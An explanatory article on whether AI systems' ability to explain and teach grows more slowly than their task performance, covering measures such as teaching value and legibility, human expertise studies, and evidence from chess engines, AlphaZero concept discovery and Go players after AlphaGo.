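# Does the ability to explain grow more slowly than the ability to perform?

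## How doing and explaining can be measured against each other

The performance of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how well it does a task, measured by a score on the task itself, such as the share of games it wins or problems it solves. An explanation is anything the system produces so that someone else can learn the task, check the answer or predict the system's behaviour. Performance has risen quickly in many fields. Whether explanation has improved with it matters to people who hope to learn from these systems or have to decide whether to rely on them.

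The question has no single answer, because explaining can mean teaching someone, letting someone check a result, or saying truthfully how one reached it. An explanation can do one of these without doing the others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, came in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, but a student reading it would learn very little. A good textbook derivation teaches well, but it may be nothing like the way its discoverer found the result.

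Many of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that can then answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. "Scale" refers to the size of a model and the data and computing power used to train it, and larger scale has generally improved performance. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like an explanation but may not be a true one. Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which lets researchers study teaching without human learners. One puzzling finding, called the capacity gap, is that past some point a stronger teacher produces a worse student of a given size.

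### A measure for each kind of explanation

For teaching, the measure is teaching value: how much a learner's own score rises after receiving the explanation, compared with a learner who did not receive it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, give this a precise form. They draw two groups at random from the same population. One group briefly studies examples of the task, and the other briefly studies a machine's explanation of what it learned from those examples. Both groups then put the material away and work on new cases. The formula is a subtraction:

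*teaching value = mean score with the explanation − mean score without it*

A comparison group that gets no explanation is essential, because people improve at most tasks through practice alone. An explanation can also make performance worse by confusing learners who would have managed better by themselves.

The relevant quality for checking is legibility, or how easily a weaker reader, human or machine, can follow and check a solution. Researchers can give a reader a mixture of right and wrong solutions and measure how often the reader tells them apart, or how long the reader needs. If half the solutions are right, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A legible solution does not necessarily teach, since a reader may confirm every line of a calculation and still be unable to do the next calculation. Training for legibility can also reduce accuracy. If a model trained only for correct answers solves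 80 problems in 100, and one trained for easy checking as well solves 74, the loss of six percentage points is called the legibility tax.

Truthful reporting is the hardest of these to measure. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the answer, and nobody can simply look that up inside a large model. Researchers therefore often test a related property, counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. An observer who believes this will predict that the model would approve the same application with twice the income. The researchers then run the altered application through the model to check the prediction. The score is the share of correct predictions over many such alterations,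 and it is most informative when compared with the share that observers get right without an explanation.

Good predictions are only indirect evidence that an explanation is faithful. If the model relied on the applicant's postcode, but the alterations changed postcode and income together, an observer would predict well from an explanation that wrongly cited income.

### Michie's criteria

The idea of scoring an explanation by how much it helps the person who receives it is much older than language models. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed it in 1988 as part of a three-level classification, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates as a goal for automated research. A weak machine learner gets better at prediction as it sees more data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbolic form, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong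 one must teach what it has learned to a human, who must then perform better than after studying the data alone.

No one tested the top level for about thirty years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits the first demonstration to Stephen Muggleton and colleagues in 2018. They invented a small chemistry in which some pairs of substances react and others do not. The hidden rule had the same structure as the relation "grandparent of", but the materials did not reveal this. A program that learns logical rules from examples found the rule. Only one of 22 students found it from the same examples. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 on new cases, and 5.24 after reading the program's rule. A separate group of 21, who saw the rule without first searching for it, averaged 4.33. Comparing that group with the unaided one gives a teaching value of about 2.6 points on a seven-point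 test.

That is a large effect, but the conditions were favourable. The students already knew the programming language in which the rule was written, and the rule was short, hard to discover, and easy to apply once seen. Much of what a modern system learns may not be like this rule.

A trial by Ai and colleagues shows how a system can appear to reach the ultra-strong level without doing so. The researchers wanted to teach people to find a broken component in an electrical circuit efficiently. The best strategy is to pick the test that comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half, so that either outcome eliminates about half of them. A rule-learning program worked out the strategy, and language models put it into plain English. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 also read brief ones by human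 experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two puzzles with the same underlying structure. Participants who started out better did gain from the experts' brief explanations on circuits, but got no measurable benefit from the models' longer ones. This analysis was exploratory and covered a small subgroup, so it is weak evidence at most.

Language models acting as judges had meanwhile rated explanations from the same process above the hand-made templates that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments. The models involved, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by now, and newer ones might well write better lessons, but a high rating for an explanation is still no substitute for testing learners.

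### Why two growth curves do not settle the question

Michie's top level is a threshold that a system either meets or does not, but finding out whether explanation grows more slowly than performance requires measuring both over time. The two growth curves usually have different units, so their slopes can't be compared directly. For example, a model's performance may be a percentage on a programming test while its teaching value is a number of exam marks. Rescaling either axis changes how steep its curve looks.

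Putting teacher and learner on the same scale is of limited help. In an invented example, a learner scores 40 on a test, and a teacher who scores 60 raises the learner's score to 50. Some years later, a better teacher, who scores 90, raises the same learner from 40 to 58.

| | Earlier teacher | Later teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 60 | 90 |
| Learner's score before teaching | 40 | 40 |
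| Learner's score after teaching | 50 | 58 |
| Teaching value | 10 | 18 |
| Skill gap before teaching | 20 | 50 |
| Share of the skill gap closed | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Distance remaining | 10 | 32 |

For simplicity, we assume the learner would have stayed at 40 without teaching. Teaching value rises from 10 to 18, so any sensible learner would choose the later teacher. But the share of the skill gap closed, which is the learner's gain divided by the distance between teacher and learner before teaching, falls from 0.50 to 0.36. The distance remaining after the lesson more than triples, from 10 points to 32.

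Whether explanation grows more slowly than performance also depends on whether growth is measured in points or percentages. The teacher's score rose by 30 points and teaching value by 8, so explanation grew more slowly in absolute terms. But the score rose by 50% and teaching value by 80%, so explanation grew faster in proportion. The claim that explanation is falling behind therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which measure they are using.

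Some of the measures are also much more demanding than others. The remaining distance follows from the other two quantities:

*distance remaining = (1 − share closed) × skill gap before teaching*

For the later teacher this is 0.64 × 50 = 32. To leave the learner only 10 points behind, as the earlier teacher did, the later teacher would have to close 80% of the gap and bring the learner to 80. Few teachers could do that in a lesson of the same length. A growing distance is therefore roughly what we should expect whenever performance improves quickly, and it is weak evidence that the explanations are defective.

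The share closed is a better guide to whether teaching keeps pace with skill, but it has its own bias. If both teachers had raised the learner to 50, the shares would have been 0.50 and 0.20, even though both lessons would have helped the learner equally. A falling share can therefore mean that explanations got worse, or that they stayed as good while the teacher became more skilled. Only the teaching value distinguishes these cases, so both measures are needed.

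The result also depends on what the systems have to explain. A fixed-task comparison asks weaker and stronger systems to explain the same task, as in the table. A frontier comparison looks at how well each system explains the hardest things it can do. Suppose an older model could barely manage school algebra and a newer one proves original theorems. The newer model may explain algebra far better than the older one did, yet almost no reader may be able to follow its theorems. Someone who studied the algebra lessons would correctly report progress, and someone who studied the theorems would correctly report a widening gap.

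Frontier comparisons are closer to what worries people about very capable systems, but they are harder to carry out. Each system is tested on different tasks, so a ten-point gain for one is not equivalent to a ten-point gain for another, and at the frontier there may be no learner with enough background to take the test. Most experiments with human learners therefore use fixed tasks. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 118 people discuss problem-solving strategies with a language model and then carry out the solutions alone, so the model could help only through what the person had taken in. People tended to get better results with models that had higher benchmark scores. But Shi and colleagues call the relationship notably inconsistent, with significant outliers, so a model's benchmark score did not reliably predict how much it helped people.

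### How well skilled people explain

It would be unfair to hold machines to a standard that people do not meet, so it helps to know how closely skill and teaching go together in humans. In *Tips From the Top* (2022), a series of experiments with 8,693 participants, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that the best performers often do not give the best advice, although most people assume they do.

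*Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, describes research that mainly used a word game. Players had 60 seconds to find as many words as they could in a grid of letters. In the central experiment, 100 advisers played six rounds and then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round, after which some received advice from a randomly chosen adviser and others received none, and then all played five more rounds. Advice helped, but advice from the best players helped no more, on average, than advice from the others. An experiment with darts gave a similar pattern.

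Teaching value stayed flat as the adviser's performance rose. Better advisers were further ahead of the people they advised, so the same teaching value must have closed a smaller share of the skill gap.

The players did not notice this, and rated the top performers' advice as more helpful even though they knew nothing about who had written it. To find out why, two assistants who did not know the hypotheses coded the advice for seven properties, including how articulate and how authoritative it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and that number had no relation to how much they improved. Ai and colleagues later found the same mismatch between ratings and results when language models were the judges.

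A minute-long word game is a narrow basis for conclusions about expertise in general, and the experimenters did not claim that an adviser's skill never matters. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, notes that players with more time might eventually have taken in the longer lists of suggestions and done better than the others. Young also reports a distinction between advice on how to do something and advice on what to do, which applies well to machines too. For example, a successful investor who cannot teach investing may still have stock tips worth following.

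One reason skilled people explain badly is that they misjudge beginners. In two studies reported in *The curse of expertise*, Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. Those with more expertise predicted less accurately. They underestimated the novices' difficulties, and techniques meant to correct this error helped them little. Hinds suggested that people of intermediate skill may be better judges.

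Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, later measured the effect as it developed. They gave 131 students the same 40 trivia questions three times, with the correct answers as feedback, and each time asked what percentage of people who had not studied the questions would know each answer. The true average was 44%. As the students' own accuracy rose from 43% to 88%, their average estimate for others rose from 53% to 57%. They also became somewhat worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, with the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty falling from 0.55 to 0.49. These changes are modest, but they came from roughly an hour or less of learning trivia, while experts have years of learning that beginners lack. Tullis and Feder think the students' estimates got worse because people who have learned an answer no longer struggle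 to find it, and so lose a useful clue to its difficulty, not because the students relied too heavily on their own knowledge.

However, a quick test can miss some of the benefit of expert teaching. In *Bothered by Abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) had experts and beginners teach novices to wire an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract statements and fewer concrete ones. Their pupils did worse than the beginners' pupils on that circuit, but better on a different task in the same field. A teaching value therefore always depends on the test used to measure it. An experimenter who tests learners only on the task they have just practised may undervalue a teacher who conveys the general idea.

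### What could cause a lag

Where explanation lags behind performance, there are at least four possible causes. They can act together, but they would have different effects, so evidence from particular systems can help separate them.

The gap may arise because training rewards answers and not explanations. Developers commonly score a model on whether its final answer is right, which does not push its explanations to become clearer as its accuracy improves. If this is the main cause, rewarding clarity directly should narrow the gap, perhaps with some loss of accuracy (a "legibility tax"). Shi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their outliers. They argue that models need to be optimized specifically for transferring knowledge to people, because this ability does not automatically improve with scores.

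The limit may instead lie with the person receiving the explanation. People have limited time, memory and background, so an explanation can be correct and complete but still too much for them. Lun Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested this with simple two-person games, using the idea of a "cognitive window", roughly the range within which an explanation demands less of a learner than working the problem out unaided. Learners given a machine-made explanation inside the window did significantly better than people who taught themselves, while those given one outside it did significantly worse than people who had no help. If so, a stronger reader should get more out of the same text, and shortening an explanation may help more than improving its content.

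Explanation may also lag behind performance because the subject gets harder. A system that moves from school exercises to research problems has more to explain, so its readers could understand a smaller part of what it does even while its explanations steadily improve. In that case, the lag should appear when systems are compared at the limit of what each can do, and disappear when the task stays fixed. If a stronger system explains an easy, unchanged task worse than a weaker one does, the difficulty of the subject cannot be the cause.

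Finally, the system may lack access to its own workings. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of human skill that "we can know more than we can tell", and any system might perform well by means it cannot report. An outsider who studies the system's behaviour could then explain that behaviour better than the system can.

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) found that novice tutors came closer to experts' scores when they used guidance drawn from the experts' behaviour than when they used the experts' own account. To produce the first kind of guidance, the language model GPT-4o read mathematics dialogues that each ended in a pupil's mistake, along with expert teachers' replies, and wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. The experts' own account was a three-step guide that earlier researchers had built from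 interviews with expert tutors. The novices were tested on their written replies to pupils' mistakes, with between 85 and 99 people in each group after exclusions.

In that experiment, a language model rated how useful, caring and human-sounding each reply was. Cho and colleagues checked the model against experienced tutors, but no pupil took a test, and ratings have already proved a poor guide to learning. Still, the result shows that when skilled people explain what they do, they can leave out something that is visible in their behaviour. The corresponding experiment on a machine would compare its description of its method with one that an outside observer drew from its behaviour alone.

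## Chess programs as teachers, from endgame tables to AlphaZero

Chess has the longest record of people trying to learn from machines that play better than they do. For most of that time the programs gave moves and scores but no description of a method, so people had to work out any lessons from the play. Performance is easy to track because both players and programs have Elo ratings, which estimate strength from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

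### Perfect play with no reasons attached

An endgame table is a database of every legal position with a given small set of pieces. It lists the result of each position under perfect play and the number of moves needed to reach that result.

A program builds the table by working backwards from checkmate. It first marks every position in which White has already won. Next it marks every position with White to move from which White can reach a marked one. It marks a position with Black to move only if every legal Black move leads to a marked position. The program repeats these steps until a full pass adds nothing new. White can't force a win from any position still unmarked. Captures lead into smaller endings, so the program needs the tables for those first.

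If D(p) is the number of single moves, by either side, from position p until mate, the rule for a won position is:

*White to move: D(p) = 1 + the smallest D(q)*

*Black to move: D(p) = 1 + the largest D(q)*

Here q ranges over the positions one legal move away that White can still win. If White can move to a position with 6 moves left or one with 10, the entry is 7.

As an explanation, the table has two of the three virtues described earlier. Anyone can check an entry against its neighbours, and the entry is a perfectly faithful account of why the program prefers a move, which is that the move leads to a smaller number. But that reason does not carry over to the next position, so it teaches nothing to a player who has to play without the table.

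The ending of king and two bishops against king and knight became the best-known test of whether people could learn from such a table. Endgame manuals had generally treated it as a draw, because the defender can set up a compact formation, published by Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz in 1851, that seemed impossible to break. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson completed a table showing that the side with the bishops can break the formation and nearly always wins, though capturing the knight or giving mate may take as many as 66 moves.

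John Roycroft, an English composer of endgame studies who founded the first long-running journal devoted to them, then tried to master the ending using the table. He could look up perfect play from the positions he studied, and few people were better prepared to understand it, but after long study he still could not win reliably against the table's defence. In 1987 Donald Michie and the computer scientist Ivan Bratko discussed the case as a problem of turning many correct facts into knowledge a person can use. A year later, Michie made his demand that a machine should teach what it has learned.

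One man's difficulty with one ending shows that unlimited access to right answers may not be enough to teach even a specialist, though it does not prove that there was no lesson to find. Part of the trouble is that a table gives the fastest win, while a person would be better off with a slower method that is easy to remember, and somebody has to find that method. The English grandmaster John Nunn did so for many endings in three books published between 1992 and 1995, which drew on Thompson's tables for more than 20 combinations of pieces. By 2005 programmers had completed tables for every ending with up to six pieces, but each entry still gave only a result and a move count.

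### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, might seem a more promising teacher because it can't store every position and has to generalise. It learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses those outputs to explore continuations and pick the best. Between input and output, each layer of the network turns the position into a long list of numbers, called activations.

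Some of this internal activity matches ideas that chess players already have. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues accurately computed many human concepts from the trained network's activations. But the match may weaken in layers closer to the choice of move. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could read concepts such as control of the centre from the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from the deeper layers with only 50–65%.

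In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first circulated as a preprint in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity, given by a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results, written v · z, where z is the list of activations, gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

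To decide which layers to search, they fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions that each set occupied. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The layer that produces the move probabilities showed a similar excess. The raw positions did not, so more varied positions in AlphaZero's games could not alone explain the difference.

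They then picked out positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions are likely to involve something that the program learned late. For each one, the search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected lines. Schut and colleagues looked for the simplest list of weights that scores the preferred line at least as high as a rejected one at every step t:

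*minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for all t*

The plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign the rejected one. Minimising the sum pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequality as written, so a further condition, such as a minimum margin, has to rule that out. When a good plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

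One comparison is not enough to identify a concept. Suppose a layer has three activations, (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 4) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) separate the two lines, since 5 is more than 1, but so do the weights (0, 0, −1), since −1 is more than −4. Either set of weights could be the concept. Each further comparison rules out some candidates, so the researchers compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off at several points.

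Most of the directions found this way were useless as lessons, because some stood for familiar ideas and others applied to only one position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues first tested whether a weaker network could learn each concept. For each one, they collected positions in which its direction separated the good line from the bad one. Their student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions to match the final version's move probabilities, and tested it on the rest. They also trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to show how much good examples of any kind would have helped.

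In the plotted cases, students that studied a concept's positions improved considerably more than those that studied random ones. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, the students taught a concept reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage, which also required a student that did not already know the concept, eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

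The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept out of the main directions in human games, and then out of the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games:

*novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games*

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they allowed, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 candidates in 100 survived both filters. A concept can still pass the novelty test even if some players know the idea but seldom get to use it, because the test represents human games using AlphaZero's own network.

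### The grandmaster experiment

Schut and colleagues then tried 13 of the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first attempted four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

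| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Share of the skill gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 0.22 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 0.15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 0.29 |

The last column uses 100% as AlphaZero's score because its moves define the right answers. All four players improved, with the lowest starter gaining the most and the highest starter gaining the least. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

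In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, and retreated it to e3 only after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a wasted move. White can then give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and get the better position. With the pawn on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose. The player assigned this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

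The concept itself is much harder to describe. Schut and colleagues describe it roughly as using tactics to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive goals, and warn that this may miss some of its depth. A second puzzle for the same concept involves an unusual pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board, and they concede that the connection between the two puzzles isn't obvious. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly because it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

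The experiment is encouraging, but it was small and had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between. The gains are therefore not teaching values in the strict sense. The second set might have been easier by chance, or the players might have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong and so looked for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, but think players at this level are less prone to it because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. A group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, like the comparison used for the student networks, would have helped to test both explanations.

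The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. But the scores are whole numbers, and there were eight rises, three ties and two falls, for a total gain of 11. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least about 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant at that value, but it is less certain than the published figure implies.

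### Putting an engine's judgement into words

Grandmasters can learn from moves alone because they can often reconstruct the reasons, but most players need someone to explain them. An ordinary chess engine such as Stockfish, a free program far stronger than any human, scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of 130 means an advantage worth 1.3 pawns, but it does not show where the advantage comes from.

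In 2025 Jaechang Kim and colleagues gave a language model concepts extracted from a chess engine so that it could comment on moves in terms a player would recognise. They also had a language model grade such commentary, using a reference commentary and engine analysis. This kind of grading can fail badly. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a comment that scored 4.9 out of 5 for relevance although two of its three main claims were false.

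Hebbar and colleagues built a stricter test. A language model splits each comment into claims, and then into statements small enough to check. A judge, the language model GPT-5.4 with more than 15 chess tools, then checks each statement. One comment said that a queen move to e4 centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an advance down the e-file. The judge could confirm the first statement, but the other two were wrong because the queen did not attack b4 and a pawn blocked the file.

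The test measures correctness by the share of false statements. For coverage, it counts how many of the expert human annotators' points about the move also appear in the comment. Finally, it scores whether the comment identifies a bad move as bad. For this, it uses an F1 score, with a maximum of 100, which combines the share of bad moves that a model criticises with the share of its criticisms that are deserved. Simple accuracy would be misleading because 224 of the 265 scored moves were sound, so a commentator who praised every move would be right 84.5% of the time.

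The researchers asked models to explain 325 moves to a club-level player, first from their own knowledge and then with access to Stockfish and other chess tools. Expert points were available for 125 of the moves.

| Model | False statements, without → with tools | Expert points covered | Recognising bad moves (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 44.6% → 44.0% | 12.5 → 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% | 22.2 → 93.0 |
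| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% → 6.7% | 58.2% → 48.2% | 25.4 → 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.6% | 30.1% → 53.2% | 23.9 → 83.9 |

With an engine to consult, GPT-5.4 went from missing most bad moves to catching nearly all of them, and it made fewer than half as many false statements. Yet it covered no more of the points the experts thought worth mentioning, so better information about the position did not improve its choice of what to explain. Claude and DeepSeek, however, covered considerably more with tools than without. Gemini's coverage fell, mostly because it used up its allowance of tool calls and wrote nothing for 25 of the 125 moves. It covered 60.3% of the expert points on the rest.

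Choosing the best comment for each move from all the models and settings would have raised coverage of the expert points to 83.1%, so most of the ideas appeared in at least one model's comments. A good annotator also knows which moves need more explanation, and models have been poor at judging this too. According to *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), GPT-5 gave every move in a game two or three sentences, whether it was a routine developing move or a critical sacrifice.

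These scores depend on a fallible judge. Four strong amateur players checked 50 of its verdicts. Each agreed with 83–94% of its verdicts on claims it had marked wrong, but with only 14–57% on claims it had marked right. The judge had marked only 15 of the 50 claims right, so the second range is rough, but it suggests that the commentary contains more mistakes than the table shows. The judge was also stricter about coverage, crediting the models with 33% of the expert points in a sample where two players credited them with 41–47%.

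The larger omission is that coverage does not measure whether comments are useful. It counts every expert point equally, although a beginner and a club player need different ones, and Hebbar and colleagues did not test whether anyone learned from the comments. Human annotations are also an imperfect standard. For *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), researchers gathered about 25,000 examples from chess books and forums to train a commentary model. About 10,000 remained after they filtered out poor ones, including any that contradicted an engine.

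### A model that plays and explains

A language model that consults an engine is still commenting on the engine's judgement rather than its own. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) combined the two in one system, QUEEN. They connected the internal layers of a strong chess network from the Leela family, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, to a small language model, and trained the connection with questions about the board. Then they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger language model, write sample explanations to show QUEEN the format.

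The system then improved over seven rounds of training. In each round it suggested three moves for a position and explained the position that would follow each one. Another language model merged the three explanations into one explanation of the original position, covering why the best move was best and what was wrong with the others. The researchers discarded the merged version if its predicted line of play was illegal or if Stockfish rated that line worse than the system's original one. They trained the system on the remaining explanations, so that it learned to write directly what had previously required a search. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same online scale.

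| Model | Rating | Puzzles with no mistake in the predicted line | Structure of the explanation (1–5) | Use of chess concepts (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 68.8% | 3.51 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 66.9% | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 65.1% | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 35.6% | 2.82 | 2.94 |

QUEEN is by far the best player in the table but the worst at using chess concepts correctly. Its advantage also shrinks when it has to justify a move rather than just choose one. On the puzzles, its first move avoided a mistake 91.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Gemini, a lead of about nine points. The lead fell to two points when the whole predicted line had to be free of mistakes.

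The training method probably explains the low score. The filter in each round checked only the moves, and the model that merged the explanations was told to add nothing new. If an explanation mentioned a pin or a fork that was not on the board, the mistake could pass into the next round's training data as long as the moves were good. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the low score to errors spreading in this way. This fits the first possible cause of a lag set out earlier, that training rewards answers but not explanations. In another version, the researchers replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's samples with explanations from fixed templates. After three rounds that version was rated 2497, against 2346 for QUEEN at the same point, so QUEEN's strength evidently did not come from well-written examples.

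There are three reasons for caution about these results. QUEEN's weak prose may be partly due to its size, since it has only about 4 billion adjustable parameters, roughly a thousandth of what Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the large commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the prose and gave its own explanations the highest mark for concepts. The study also reports concept scores only for the finished system, so it doesn't show whether QUEEN's prose improved, stayed the same or got worse while its rating rose by 900 points.

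### Better teachers or better sources

None of these studies made a fixed-task comparison, in which comparable players would learn the same material from engines of different strengths. The available evidence suggests that people and other programs can extract better lessons from stronger engines. Thompson's table settled a question that endgame writers had got wrong for over a century, but someone like Nunn still had to turn its contents into advice. AlphaZero provided the moves that the grandmasters studied, while Schut and colleagues decided where to look, which ideas to keep and which examples to show. Access to Stockfish made language models much more accurate, but the models still had to select what was worth saying.

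Whether a chess program is a teacher or only a source depends on the pupil. If the grandmasters really improved, they learned something from AlphaZero's moves without any commentary, and a club player shown the same moves would probably have learned much less. As engines improve, fewer people may well be able to learn from their moves alone.

More playing strength would not obviously help with this, because a teacher also needs to know what the pupil is likely to get wrong. Hinds found that skilled people often misjudge that. Some researchers have therefore built chess programs with a different aim, such as Maia, which predicts the move that a human player of a given level would make, even when it is a mistake. Hebbar and colleagues used its successor, Maia-2, to find 100 positions where people were likely to go wrong. They tested the commentary models on these positions, but gave them only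 the position and the move, without indicating the mistake a player would be tempted to make.

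## Go players after AlphaGo

Chess engines overtook people gradually, which makes it hard to separate their influence on human play from other changes over the same decades. The change was sudden in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Before 2016 no program had beaten one of the world's best players. Less than two years later, anyone with a good computer could study with a program stronger than all of them. Since good records of professional games go back decades, researchers can treat the arrival of these programs as a natural experiment in how much experts learn from a system that shows them what to do but gives no reasons in words.

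### From published games to open engines

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Lee had expected to win all five. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that the program put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Players could replay the games, but DeepMind did not release the program, so they could only guess the purpose of its moves and how it would have responded if Lee had played differently.

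Public engines removed that obstacle in 2017. In February an update gave the program Leela deep-learning methods similar to AlphaGo's, and the open-source Leela Zero followed on 25 October. A player can load any position into such an engine and see several candidate moves, each with an estimated probability of winning and a predicted sequence of later moves. The player can also try a different move and see the reply.

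### How much professionals improved

Researchers usually score a player's move against the move the engine would have chosen in the same position:

*gap = win probability after the engine's move − win probability after the player's move*

Both probabilities come from the engine. If they are 54% and 51%, the gap is 3 percentage points. A gap of zero usually means the player played the engine's preferred move.

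In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths applied this kind of comparison to more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Scientific American reported that decision quality stayed fairly uniform for 66 years and began to climb only after 2016–2017. The researchers also scored novelty, which was higher the earlier in a game a player departed from all previously recorded play. Novelty rose sharply at about the same time as decision quality. Before AlphaGo, new moves contributed less to good play on average than familiar ones, but afterwards novelty was associated with better decisions. However, a move that is new to the human record may be one the player learned from an engine before the game.

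The best source on how much professionals' openings improved is *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* by Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), who scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games played from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release in February 2017, the average skill gap was 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards it was 0.756 points smaller, so about 31% of the gap had closed, at least for openings and as this engine measures them. The gain grew gradually, from about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release. Professionals may not consult engines during a match, so the improvement must have come from what they had learned beforehand.

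Players under 27 when Leela came out improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, and their win rate against older opponents rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted much less interest. Professionals at every level benefited, the weakest slightly more than the strongest. The gap shrank by up to 49% for the bottom fifth of players and up to 45% for the top tenth.

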